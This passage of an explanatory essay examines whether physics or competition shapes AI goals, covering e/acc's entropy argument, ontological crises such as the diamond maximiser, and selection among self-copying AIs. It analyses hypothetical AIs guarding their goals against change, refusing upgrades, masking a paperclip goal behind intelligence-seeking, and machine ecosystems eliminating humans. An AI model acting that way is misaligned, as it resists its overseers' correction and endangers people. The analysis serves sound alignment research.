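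England's formula sets a minimum dissipation for reproduction, much as Landauer's does for erasing information, and physicists disagree about whether it is right. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived the underlying relation in another way and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general method but not its application to living things. England assumes that each replicator copies itself at a constant rate and also turns back into its original ingredients at a constant rate. Kolchinsky shows that no replicator can do both, because the minimum dissipation for each new copy would then rise without limit as the population grew. A real bacterium decays into other waste products, so its growth and decay are separate processes, and no universal law connects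 them.

England later studied matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight. His idea, dissipative adaptation, is roughly that, other things being equal, such matter is more likely to end up in arrangements that absorbed and gave off a lot of energy as they formed. The effective accelerationists, who want technology and AI to advance as fast as possible, built a philosophy on this idea. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), two of the movement's pseudonymous founders, set out the argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

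Jezos and bayeslord start from the claim that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy. In their view, life reproduces because more living things use up free energy faster. Intelligence is a faster version of the same process, since it finds patterns that help a living thing get resources, and markets do this on a larger scale. The two conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help create greater and smarter civilisations that find and use ever more energy. They have no particular attachment to biological life and expect intelligence to move to other materials.

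If this were right, physics would supply a final goal. It would also seem to explain why intelligence and the pursuit of energy go together, though the instrumental convergence thesis already explains that without assuming that the universe has a goal.

### Whether entropy favours minds

The argument depends first on the prediction that thermodynamics favours a universe full of intelligent life. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but denies that it supports this prediction. The theory applies to a system that receives energy from an outside source, and as far as anyone knows the universe as a whole has no such source. The theory does apply to planets, but it predicts little about them. The Earth would absorb sunlight and send heat back into space even if nothing lived on it. Mercury takes in roughly as much solar energy in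 total as the Earth does, and is lifeless. Whether life appears depends on details of chemistry that nobody can infer from the amount of energy passing through a planet.

A commenter on the essay disputed one of its examples, arguing that a tree does turn sunlight into heat more efficiently than bare soil. The essay's author replied that this depends on factors such as the colour of the soil. The commenter also quoted England's 2015 warning that matter that has absorbed a lot of energy may not go on absorbing it, and that sometimes the most likely result is a heap of broken glass, not a goblet that keeps ringing.

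On the largest scale, the prediction favours black holes over life. Most of the entropy in the observable universe belongs to its outer horizon, and most of the rest belongs to black holes. Throwing a mass of nutrients into a black hole produces far more entropy than letting bacteria feed on it. The essay describes a hypothetical civilisation that uses all the light of the Milky Way and stops two black holes from merging to protect an inhabited system. This prevents more entropy than the civilisation would produce in billions of years. Someone who wanted as much entropy as possible would do better to feed black holes than to build a civilisation.

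### Whether a tendency is a purpose

Even if the prediction were true, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help bring it about. A reader of the manifesto imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that isn't a reason for her to die.

According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accelerationists tend to answer this objection by saying it is pointless to fight the universe, because the universe will win. But if the outcome is certain, no one needs to help bring it about. If people can speed it up or slow it down, they have a choice, and physics doesn't determine which they should prefer. The LessWrong essay draws a comparison with the law of gravity, which someone who has fallen out of an aeroplane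 doesn't get to accept or reject.

The second law of thermodynamics, like gravity, holds whatever an agent wants, so it can't favour one final goal over another. A paperclip maximiser and a nurse both obey it. So would an agent whose only final goal was to keep the total entropy of the universe as low as possible. Everything that agent did would produce some entropy, but it could still pursue its goal by preventing waste, and it might put out stars to save their fuel.

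Thermodynamics supports the accelerationists less than they suppose, even as a guide to subgoals. It gives most agents a reason to gather free energy, as they say, but also a reason not to waste it. The civilisations in the aestivation dispute would use theirs as sparingly as they could. A change of terms in the manifesto partly obscures this, since it begins with turning free energy into entropy and ends with turning it into "utility". Burning a forest produces plenty of entropy, but whether it produces any utility depends on what somebody wants.

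An agent could adopt entropy as its final goal. One contributor to *What's the deal with effective accelerationism (e/acc)*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests that some accelerationists have done roughly this. On this account, they noticed that many things they liked, such as growth and invention, use a lot of energy. They began to judge the world by its energy use because that was easier to measure, then forgot that it was only a measure. This is speculation about other people's motives, but the orthogonality thesis allows for such a mind as readily as for one that wants paperclips.

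England's own paper doesn't support the accelerationists who see a will in the universe. He writes that physicists can't attribute any more agency to the atoms in a bacterium than to the atoms in the sugar it eats. An observer has to decide what counts as a bacterium before his equations can be used to count copies of one.

The manifesto also claims that more intelligent systems will gain more resources and so outlast the others. This claim is about competition and doesn't require a cosmic will, and it could be true even if England's theory were wrong. But it doesn't guarantee that the winners would have goals anyone admires. The LessWrong essay points out that the best replicator might be a mindless maker of paperclips.

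## The diamond maximiser and goals stated in outdated physics

One advantage of entropy over paperclips as a final goal is that physicists have a formula for it. Most goals concern things like paperclips, hospitals or friends, which don't appear in any fundamental theory of physics. An agent that adopts a better theory of physics may therefore find that its goal refers to things the new theory leaves out. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis.

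The usual example is a machine that tries to turn as much of the universe as it can into diamond. *Ontology identification*, a reference article from Arbital, uses diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The imagined machine has unlimited computing power, a processor that nothing outside can damage, and no rivals, which rules out most of the other things that could go wrong.

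### From atoms to quantum fields

The machine's goal has to refer to its model of the outside world. If the goal were to see diamonds through its webcam, the machine would do best to seize control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds. Because the goal refers to the model, it can use only terms that the model contains.

Suppose the programmers know the chemistry of 1900 but no nuclear physics. Their model treats every atom as a basic object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. This gives a definite answer for anything the model can describe. Graphite scores nothing because each of its atoms is bonded to only three others.

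Then the machine discovers that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. Its new model has no type-6 objects, which is how the old model represented carbon atoms. Common sense suggests that carbon atoms had six protons all along, and that the machine should keep counting them. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding", and nobody has a general formula for it.

Common sense doesn't settle every case. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, but it is slightly heavier and unstable, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen within about 5,700 years. The programmers never said whether it counts as carbon, because they didn't know it existed. One machine might store carbon-14 in its diamonds and another might throw it out, and both would be following what the programmers wrote. Learning more about neutrons won't tell the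 machine which to do. *Ontology identification* compares this with the question of how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible can sort the world into people and everything else. Once she learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them, she has to decide what she valued about people.

Next the machine learns quantum field theory, in which even protons are patterns in underlying fields. Electrons no longer have exact positions, and two atoms can share them to varying degrees, so "exactly four bonds" needs a cut-off that nobody has supplied. A region could also be in a superposition, a combination of a diamond state and a graphite state. The original definition doesn't determine how much diamond that region contains.

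The machine could do worse if its programmers had allowed it to consider only universes made of classical atoms. It would still see the results of quantum experiments, and its simplest explanation would be that it lives inside an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its webcam. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer, and its actions would be hard to predict.

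A machine that can believe in quantum physics may behave just as strangely if it values only diamond made from fundamental carbon atoms. Suppose it is 99.9999 per cent sure that no such atoms exist, and gives every outcome in a universe without them a utility of 0. Making a thousand tonnes of what people call diamond then has an expected utility of 0. If some bizarre act would have a utility of 100 in a universe with such atoms, its expected utility is 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001. The machine therefore prefers the bizarre act, because only the one-in-a-million chance that such atoms exist affects its choices.

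A realistic machine would probably run into the problem well before it discovered any new physics. It couldn't model the world atom by atom, so it would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamond, its utility function might still be defined in terms of the old one.

### Translating an old goal into a new model

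de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a utility function across such a change. The agent has an old model O₀, a utility function U that scores its states, and a new model O₁ that it now believes. The agent needs a map φ (phi) from the states of the new model to those of the old one. It can then take a situation as it now understands it, work out what it would once have called it, and look up the old score. The new utility function is U ∘ φ, which means "apply φ, then U".

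Often no single old state matches a new one, so φ gives probabilities. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states o:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(o given s) × U(o).

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map back from the old model to the new, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. He then tests the pair by prediction. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict what some action will do, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. If T₀ and T₁ are the tables that show where an action leads in each model, the test is whether

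T₁ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ φ.

He applies the same test in the other direction, and a similar test to what the agent expects to see. A computer then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch. An old state and a new one correspond if they behave alike, regardless of their names.

In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The search for a mapping between the two models got stuck at several different answers, so de Blanc ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The table shows this mapping, with probabilities rounded, and adds a second goal for comparison.

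| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the agent that wanted the right end, the method gives the answer most people would. The result is odder for the agent that wanted old square 2, because the middle square is now worth half as much as the one to its left. Whether that is correct depends on why the agent wanted square 2. If it liked being one step from the left end, the middle square should be worth nothing. But neither model includes the agent's reason, so comparing the models can't recover it.

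De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and meant it as a start on the problem. It covers only models with a finite number of states, and the search takes too long for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same and that both models divide time into equal steps. A move from classical atoms to quantum fields would break several of these conditions.

The method also has a weakness when the old model was badly wrong about what the agent valued. De Blanc reasons that two models of the same reality should resemble reality, and therefore each other. But suppose a farmer wanted above all to please the storm god, and his old model had a hidden state for the god's mood. The nearest match in meteorology might be air pressure, in which case the method would make high air pressure his main goal.

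### Goals that physics can define

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) similarly imagines a machine that tries to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it comes to understand human consciousness completely and finds that there are no souls, so its goal is undefined. Tegmark suspects that the same could happen to any goal people state in today's terms, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

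Chess programs and self-driving cars avoid this because their tasks have a known setting and an end, but a superintelligence might shape the whole future of the universe. Tegmark argues that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal for it would specify how every particle should be arranged at the end of time. Physicists don't know whether time has an end, and an arrangement that the machine achieved earlier would usually not last. Most possible arrangements also contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give little guidance on ranking them.

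Tegmark concludes that people can now guarantee a programmed goal will stay well defined only if it is stated purely in physical quantities. Candidates include entropy, the computing capacity of the universe, the machine's ability to predict the future, and the share of all matter that takes the form of some organism, such as humans or *E. coli*. None of them looks attractive, and even maximising the amount of consciousness, which some theorists hope to measure physically, could favour ten billion people in agony over nine billion happy ones. Tegmark writes that we have yet to find a goal that is "both definable and desirable". He also thinks humans aren't the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so a machine with one of these goals could do better by getting rid of humans.

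His requirements for a goal are stricter than necessary. A utility function can rank outcomes without fully describing an ideal one, and its rankings can be unaffected by where almost every particle goes. It also doesn't need a final moment if it adds up scores over a whole history, with later scores counting for less.

His list is also less secure than he suggests. England pointed out that an observer has to decide what counts as a bacterium before anyone can use physics to count copies of one, so a machine that maximised *E. coli* would face the same kind of borderline cases as a diamond maximiser. "Particle arrangements" may not be safe either, since in quantum field theory particles are patterns in something more basic. *Ontology identification* points out that our current picture of what the universe is made of is less than a century old, and recommends designing machines on the assumption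 that it may change again.

His worry about desirability is harder to answer. If physics did restrict the goals that a superintelligence could keep, the remaining ones might concern things like entropy and computing capacity rather than people. Even if physical limits ruled out a machine's foolish goals, the goals that remained might not be good for people.

### Taylor's oblique angle

In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, made changes of ontology part of a general argument against strong orthogonality. Bostrom's graph shows intelligence and final goals at right angles, meaning that they can vary independently. Taylor also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls diagonality, in which all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without leading all agents to the same ones,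 because the part of a mind that holds its goals isn't cleanly separate from the part that learns.

Taylor argues that goals will tend to vary with intelligence, because goals are naturally stated in terms of an ontology and more intelligent agents have more realistic ontologies. Paperclips are a convenient category for a mind of roughly human ability. A much simpler mind couldn't represent them, and a much more intelligent one might find them an awkward way to divide up the world. A translation like de Blanc's could restore the old goal, but Taylor, who has studied the problem, expects any such translation to distort something.

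She also argues from the limits on what any mind can compute. No real computer could work out exact expected utilities over every way the world might be, so agents of modest intelligence can't easily have the perfectly coherent preferences that decision theory describes. Some may have circular preferences, like the chess robot's over Memphis, New York and Chicago. As agents become more intelligent, they have reason to remove such inconsistencies, which means changing what they want, so a highly intelligent agent can't easily have very incoherent goals.

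This seems right, but it restricts how a goal is structured much more than what the goal is about. The robot could break the circle by giving up any one of the three preferences, and might end up in any of the three cities. An agent can also be just as consistent in wanting diamonds as in wanting hospitals.

Taylor's model of a limited but improving reasoner is logical induction, an algorithm that uses a kind of betting market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and the algorithm may settle on almost any probability for these, though it keeps adjusting them to fit everything else it has learned. If some of the statements were about the value of outcomes, their probabilities would also shift from where they started, but not toward a single predetermined result.

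She also argues that beliefs and utilities are partly interchangeable. Suppose a machine thinks a seam of ore is equally likely to lie to the north or the south, and it can dig in only one place. It would get 4 tonnes from a seam to the north and 6 tonnes from a seam to the south. If each tonne has a utility of 1, digging north has an expected utility of 1/2 × 4 = 2 and digging south has an expected utility of 1/2 × 6 = 3.

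A second machine thinks the seam is twice as likely to lie to the north as to the south, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. But it cares half as much as the first machine about ore in a world where the seam is to the north. For the second machine, digging north is worth 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and digging south is worth 1/3 × 6 = 2, so it digs south, as the first does. The second machine's total for any act is two-thirds of the first's, so the two always make the same choice. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether a machine has the first set of beliefs and values or the second.

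Taylor reasons that intelligence obviously restricts what an agent believes, so if beliefs can be exchanged for values, intelligence probably restricts values too. She considers this weaker than her argument from limited computation, and it does seem weak. The exchange changes the description of the machine but not its behaviour, so it can't show that any kind of behaviour is harder for an intelligent agent. The exchange does cast doubt on the division between probabilities and utilities in the driver's sum.

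No one knows how far the axes of intelligence and values are from a right angle. Taylor guesses that they are about three degrees from being diagonal, which would mean that intelligence largely determines values, but she admits that she doesn't know what such an angle would measure.

### A goal stored in matter

In Arbital's thought experiment, the diamond maximiser's processor is protected from the world, but a real machine has no such protection. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and buttons. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and nothing in it can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is made of the same stuff as everything else in it, is much smaller than it, and can examine and alter her own parts. Standard theories of rational choice,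 including AIXI, describe agents like Alexei.

For an agent like Emmy, a goal is a physical structure. The instruction to count type-6 objects might be a pattern of charges in a memory chip, which could decay or which the machine could overwrite. Bostrom and Omohundro would expect the machine to guard this pattern, but once it discovers nuclei, guarding the pattern isn't enough. If it leaves the instruction unchanged, it will find no type-6 objects in its new model and will always count zero. It has to rewrite the instruction to go on making diamond, and its wish to keep its goal doesn't determine which version would keep it.

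Emmy's size makes this a recurring problem. She can't store an exact model of a world that contains her, so she must use approximations and will keep finding better ones. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent keeping its own goals as it improves over time and building a successor that respects them, since to an embedded agent its future self is one more part of the environment. The successor has to respect the goals of something less intelligent, which may not even be "using the right ontology".

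A machine that could read its own goal would try to work out what the humans who wrote it meant only if something in its program already made it care. Some people hope that being able to read the goal would be enough, since the machine might notice that humans wrote it and suspect that they wrote it badly. One commenter on LessWrong tells a story in which aliens arrive and announce that they designed the human race but made an error in our DNA. They meant people to torture their families, not love them, and they have brought a machine to correct this. Anyone who believed the aliens would learn something about her origins but still not want to get into the machine.

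Tegmark suspects that a machine might come to see the goal its makers gave it as banal and look for loopholes. He compares it to people who understand that natural selection shaped them to spread their genes, find this aim rather banal, and use contraceptives. But spreading genes was never these people's own goal, so using contraceptives doesn't betray it. Likewise, a machine would look for loopholes only if it already wanted something else. That could easily happen because training is imprecise, but the cause would be how people made the machine rather than anything it learned about itself.

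### Can the goal be rescued?

People's goals have survived several changes of ontology largely intact. Jewellers went on selling diamonds after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain chairs and people rather than quarks, so a revolution at the lowest level can leave those values unchanged. They add in a footnote that they would also like to know what happens when the high level changes radically. Tegmark's souls are an example of such a change, because the concept that disappears is the one the machine valued.

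*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* develops the high-level idea mathematically. It uses a framework that assigns values directly to events, such as "the vault contains diamond", whereas the view it opposes requires an agent to score complete physical descriptions of the universe. In the essay's framework, an agent can always describe an event in more detail but never needs a complete description. The only requirement is that an event's value equals the average of the values of the more detailed events that make it up, weighted by their probabilities.

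This avoids the worst of the crisis, since the diamond maximiser can go on valuing diamond whatever diamond consists of. It doesn't settle the borderline cases. Suppose the machine gave a full vault a value of 10 before it knew about isotopes. It now thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the vault contains carbon-12 diamond, which it values at x, and a 10 per cent chance that it contains carbon-14 diamond, which it values at y. The framework requires that

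0.9x + 0.1y = 10.

The machine can satisfy this by valuing both at 10, or by valuing carbon-12 at about 11.1 and carbon-14 at 0. A reviewer of the essay objected more generally that the framework offers at most a hint of a solution until someone explains what language the events are stated in and how observations should change the events' values. The reviewer prefers infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps utility functions but replaces ordinary expected values, and that has its own difficulties.

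Some high-level concepts may be guaranteed to survive translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some part of the world but explain them with different hidden quantities. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the first agent's quantity, if it meets two conditions, can be worked out from the second's. Any single part of the system must be enough to determine the quantity, and once the quantity is known, learning about one part must not help predict the others. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. A thermometer in any corner gives the same reading, and given that reading, knowing how molecules move in one corner doesn't help predict how they move in another.

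De Blanc had given the example of an agent that wants to keep a room at a certain temperature but knows only classical physics and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. The theorem suggests that this agent's goal would survive the move to quantum physics, because a quantum model that accounts for the same gas must also contain its temperature in some form. The structure of a diamond crystal might also carry over, since a sample from one end shows how the atoms are arranged at the other. But such quantities don't always exist, and Wentworth and Lorell prove that, without further assumptions, no other kind of concept is guaranteed to carry over. The theorem also applies only where the two models make the same predictions, and new physics usually replaces old physics because their predictions differ somewhere.

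When nothing guarantees a translation, an agent may have to choose one. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth is valuable and consists of moving particles. Arbital recommends the second response as a default, so an agent that learns X consists of Y would value Y as it valued X.

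The default is harder to apply when X turns out to be several things. If these people had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers, they would have to decide whether it still belonged with the heat of a fire. If they had believed heat was a fluid and come to value the fluid, they could look for the most similar fluid in the new physics, but they would probably do better to go back to what they liked about warmth before they had a theory of it. Arbital accepts that consistency can't settle such choices, since someone who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who now cares about moving particles. It appeals instead to the feelings of a person who hasn't decided yet.

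People can go back to the vaguer feelings behind their goals, but the diamond maximiser may not have any. If its whole goal is one line of code about type-6 objects, there is no earlier liking for diamonds behind it. Its designers could tell it to ask them about difficult cases, but it would then need a definition of "designer" that still works after the next change in its physics. They could also give it a rule for choosing between translations of its goal into the new physics. It would then endorse a translation, but only because its designers had made part of the choice in advance.

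The difficulty of translation isn't enough to support Taylor's argument. A commenter told her that her failure to find a satisfactory method was very weak evidence that none exists. She replied that the ideal translation would preserve the structure of the old theory exactly, and that the history of physics contains no such cases. A theorist could define some measure of distortion and minimise it, but she thinks the choice of measure would be a preference, which rationality can't supply. This is a good reason to doubt that there is one correct translation, but not to doubt that an agent can pick one and keep making diamonds. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is really many problems of very different difficulty, and that a large group of them concern changes in how finely a model divides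 the world. The discovery of nuclei belongs in that group, while the loss of the soul seems much harder to handle.

So the weak form of orthogonality survives. A superintelligence could count every nucleus with six protons as carbon and fill the galaxy with diamond, even if its first programmers would have defined carbon differently. The strong form is harder to defend. It holds that a machine that wants diamonds faces no extra difficulty compared with one that makes them because aliens are paying. Both have to find out whether carbon-14 counts. The hired machine can ask the aliens or see what they pay for, but the other has to settle the question itself and keep its answer through every later change in its understanding of physics. This extra work may be trivial for a machine with no rivals, but it could matter more if competitors with simpler goals didn't have to do it.

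## The AI among competitors and whether selection replaces its goals

In a hypothetical network of data centres, thousands of AI systems can each copy themselves, rewrite their own code and spend their earnings on more computing power. Some aim to make paperclips, some to make diamonds and some only to become more intelligent. The systems that earn more make more copies, and nobody removes a system for having a foolish goal. After a thousand rounds of copying, one goal might have spread through the network while the others had nearly vanished.

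Competition could replace the goals in a population of AIs even if no AI ever changed its own. Omohundro's chess robot would guard its goal against tampering and pass it on to every copy of itself, but the goal could still die out if the copies couldn't keep up with their competitors. The philosopher Nick Land expects intelligence to end up pursuing more intelligence, and he thinks competition would eliminate nearly every other goal.

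### Nick Land's argument

Land starts from Omohundro's drives, such as self-preservation and gathering resources, which serve almost any final goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* (Malcolm Pollack, 2017) quotes his claim that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". Land thinks the goals other people call final are instrumental goals that have grown out of proportion. For example, animals needed energy to reproduce, so natural selection gave them an appetite, and some humans now devote their lives to cooking. Land says nature has never produced a final goal any other way.

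He ranks self-improvement above the other drives because a better mind is better at everything else, including staying alive. So a machine that improved its intelligence for its own sake would outcompete one that had to divert effort to some outside goal.

Land also tries to show that refusing greater intelligence is self-defeating. He replaces the pill that would make Gandhi want to kill with one that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks that if Gandhi refuses, he is trusting something other than intelligence to tell him what is right, and he can't defend that choice without relying on intelligence.

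A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for another route to greater intelligence that was less likely to change his values, or first work out which changes would be for the worse. Someone can also rely on intelligence to achieve other goals without wanting more of it for its own sake.

The claim about nature doesn't help Land much either. If an appetite for food can become a love of cooking, then means can turn into a great variety of ends, many of which do little for survival. Pollack grants that the claim may be true, but replies that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal he likes, such as the health, harmony and happiness of human societies. Land could answer that such goals won't last, but then his case depends on competition.

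### Five burdens on a paperclip maximiser

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, published in April 2026, restates Land's view as a claim about the disadvantages of keeping a fixed goal. It disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself will stay bound to a simple goal it happened to acquire in training, but it doesn't argue that intelligence would make the machine kind. A paperclip maximiser would have to carry at least five burdens to keep such a goal. The table compares its position with that of a rival that values intelligence for its own sake.

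| What the paperclip maximiser must do | The rival's position |
|---|---|
| Learn enough science, economics and strategy to win | It must learn the same things |
| Keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its picture of the world changes | It must keep a concept of intelligence intact |
| Go on valuing paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident of training | Its own goal may be an accident too |
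| Resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable | It can accept more of these changes |
| Defend its future against competitors that pursue general ability directly | It faces the same competitors |

The essay relies most on the second burden, because the machine would have to translate its goal again each time its ontology changed. But a machine that wanted intelligence would also have to do some translating, since intelligence isn't a basic quantity in physics. One commenter noted that mathematics alone can grow in endlessly many directions, so a machine that wants "more intelligence" still has to decide which kind. It might have to choose between proving theorems faster and becoming a better military strategist.

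The third burden may not be a burden, since learning where a goal came from needn't weaken it, as the story about the aliens and human DNA suggested. According to the essay, only an oblivious machine could conquer the world without noticing that its goal came from training. One commenter predicted Yudkowsky would reply that the machine would notice but not care.

The fourth does distinguish the two machines. Suppose an upgrade would make either machine grow slightly faster but replace its present interests with an interest in whatever sells. The paperclip maximiser has a strong reason to refuse, while the rival might accept, provided the upgrade also made it more intelligent.

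The essay cites humans as further evidence that narrow goals don't last, since their evolved drives for food and status have led to particle accelerators and rockets. It concludes that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Human goals have changed, but in many directions. The essay's own examples include monasteries, concern for animals and people who ruin their lives over chess, and most of these do little to increase anyone's intelligence. This fits Taylor's view, that intelligence changes goals without making them converge, better than Land's.

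The author also lists findings that would count against the view:

- More capable models keep the literal targets of their training through major changes in their picture of the world.
- Systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited and don't drift towards keeping their options open.
- Agents with narrow, rigid goals regularly beat agents that pursue intelligence in complex environments.
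- Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs.
- A single machine gains control of everything and fixes a narrow goal in place before selection can act.

The first of these is a poor test, because a model can lose one narrow goal and acquire another. The agents in CoinRun didn't keep the goal their trainers intended, but they ran to the end of the level instead of becoming interested in intelligence. The third is much better, because it compares the two kinds of agent in direct competition.

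Some readers thought the essay was disputing a claim that the orthogonality thesis doesn't make. One critic said that the thesis concerns what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe without competitors, and that competition obviously favours some goals over others. But people often use the thesis to predict what real machines will want. In one commenter's poll, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and final goals. This prediction, which the essay calls "empirical orthogonality", can be false even if the thesis is true of possible designs.

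### What a one per cent cost does

A small disadvantage can have a large effect if it recurs in every generation. Suppose two lineages, each consisting of a machine and its descendants, start with equal amounts of hardware. The first wants intelligence and multiplies its hardware by g in each generation. The second wants paperclips and loses a fraction c of its growth to that goal, so it multiplies its hardware by only (1 − c)g. After n generations, the first lineage is ahead by a factor of

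(1 / (1 − c))ⁿ.

The growth rate g cancels out. If the second lineage loses 1 per cent to its goal each generation, c is 0.01, and after 1,000 generations the first lineage has about 23,000 times as much hardware. If the loss is 0.1 per cent, the first has only 2.7 times as much. If the second lineage loses 1 per cent only when its physics changes, and this happens ten times in the 1,000 generations, it ends up about 10 per cent behind.

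A paperclip maximiser that understood this calculation would stop making paperclips until it was safe. Until then, it would put all its resources into chips, energy and research, exactly as its rival does. Keeping its goal would use almost none of those resources, since a few lines of code take up a negligible part of a data centre. With c at 0, the factor is 1 and neither lineage gains on the other. This is instrumental convergence again, and it removes the difference that selection was supposed to act on.

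The essay anticipates this reply and grants that a paperclip maximiser can do science "for now", but says selection also tests whether a machine's motives hold up under reflection and surprise. That is a different argument, because the goal would disappear through accidental change rather than slower growth.

Such a change is possible because selection doesn't preserve a goal that makes no difference to behaviour. Humans carry a broken copy of a gene that other animals use to make vitamin C. Our ancestors could evidently get enough from their food, so those with the broken gene did no worse. A postponed interest in paperclips could disappear in the same way. If one machine in a thousand lost it in each generation and none regained it, only 37 per cent would still have it after 1,000 generations. The machines could prevent this by checking one another's goals, and they would have good reason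 to do so while they still wanted paperclips.

If the competition never ended, the paperclip maximiser might never make a paperclip, and an observer could not distinguish it from a machine that wanted only intelligence. Land would then be right about the winners' behaviour but wrong about their goals.

The factor of 23,000 also depends on a very long contest. If both lineages start with a tonne of hardware and roughly double it each generation, they will need more than the mass of the Earth after about 70 generations. By then the faster lineage is only about twice as large as the slower one. To widen the gap much further on Earth, it has to take the slower lineage's hardware or claim whatever that lineage fails to replace. The slower lineage may therefore survive indefinitely if it can defend and rebuild what it has.

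### When selection acts on hardware

Selection could also act on the parts that make up a machine. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen call their version of this idea substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system runs on. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of posts on the theory, concludes that any machine ecosystem able to maintain itself without human help would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things.

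Chips, pumps and cables wear out, so a self-sufficient system would have to run the mines, chemical plants and factories needed to replace them. Its parts would vary, and each would affect its surroundings in many small ways. If a part's side effects happened to help more parts of the same kind get built or last longer, that kind would become more common. This could happen without anyone intending it, regardless of the software's goals.

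Suppose a factory uses two designs of pump that perform equally well in every test, but one leaks a little of a chemical that dries the air. Pumps rust more slowly in dry air, so wherever that design is common, its pumps last longer. After many rounds of replacement, that design is more common and the air is drier, even though people and crops need water.

Ellen expects this difference between hardware and humans to hold in general. Human bodies depend on constant chemical reactions that work only in a narrow range of temperatures. Computer chips are made of material that hardly reacts at those temperatures. They can tolerate conditions that would kill a person, and manufacturing them requires such conditions. Landry estimates that the process would cause mass extinction in less than 500 years.

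A machine that wanted humans to flourish would try to correct such effects. Ellen replies that no control system could detect them all, and that the ones it missed would spread. He compares them to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that can manipulate rats even though they are far more complex and intelligent. It alters a rat's brain so that the smell of cat urine attracts the rat. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host.

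This argument differs from Land's because it doesn't require the final goal to change. The software could keep human flourishing as its goal while the hardware made that flourishing impossible. If Landry and Ellen are right, the physics of the parts limits what a goal can control.

One critic answered that a sufficiently capable machine could keep its industry away from inhabited planets or switch to biological parts. If neither worked, the critic added, the machine could itself notice the argument and shut down. Ellen objected that this assumes people could build a machine that keeps the right goal.

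The theory's claim that no possible design could avoid the problem still seems too strong. A side effect that kills people must change something they need, such as air or water, and a machine could measure that change without having to trace it to a particular pump. Ellen accepts that machines can control temperature and pressure, but thinks there are too many subtler conditions to track. But an outbreak of illness would give some warning of a condition nobody had thought to measure. Supporting the claim requires showing that every possible design would miss every such warning or be unable to act on it in time.

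### Wild machines and domesticated ones

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. According to Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?*, he relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. AI systems meet all three, since there are many different systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones.

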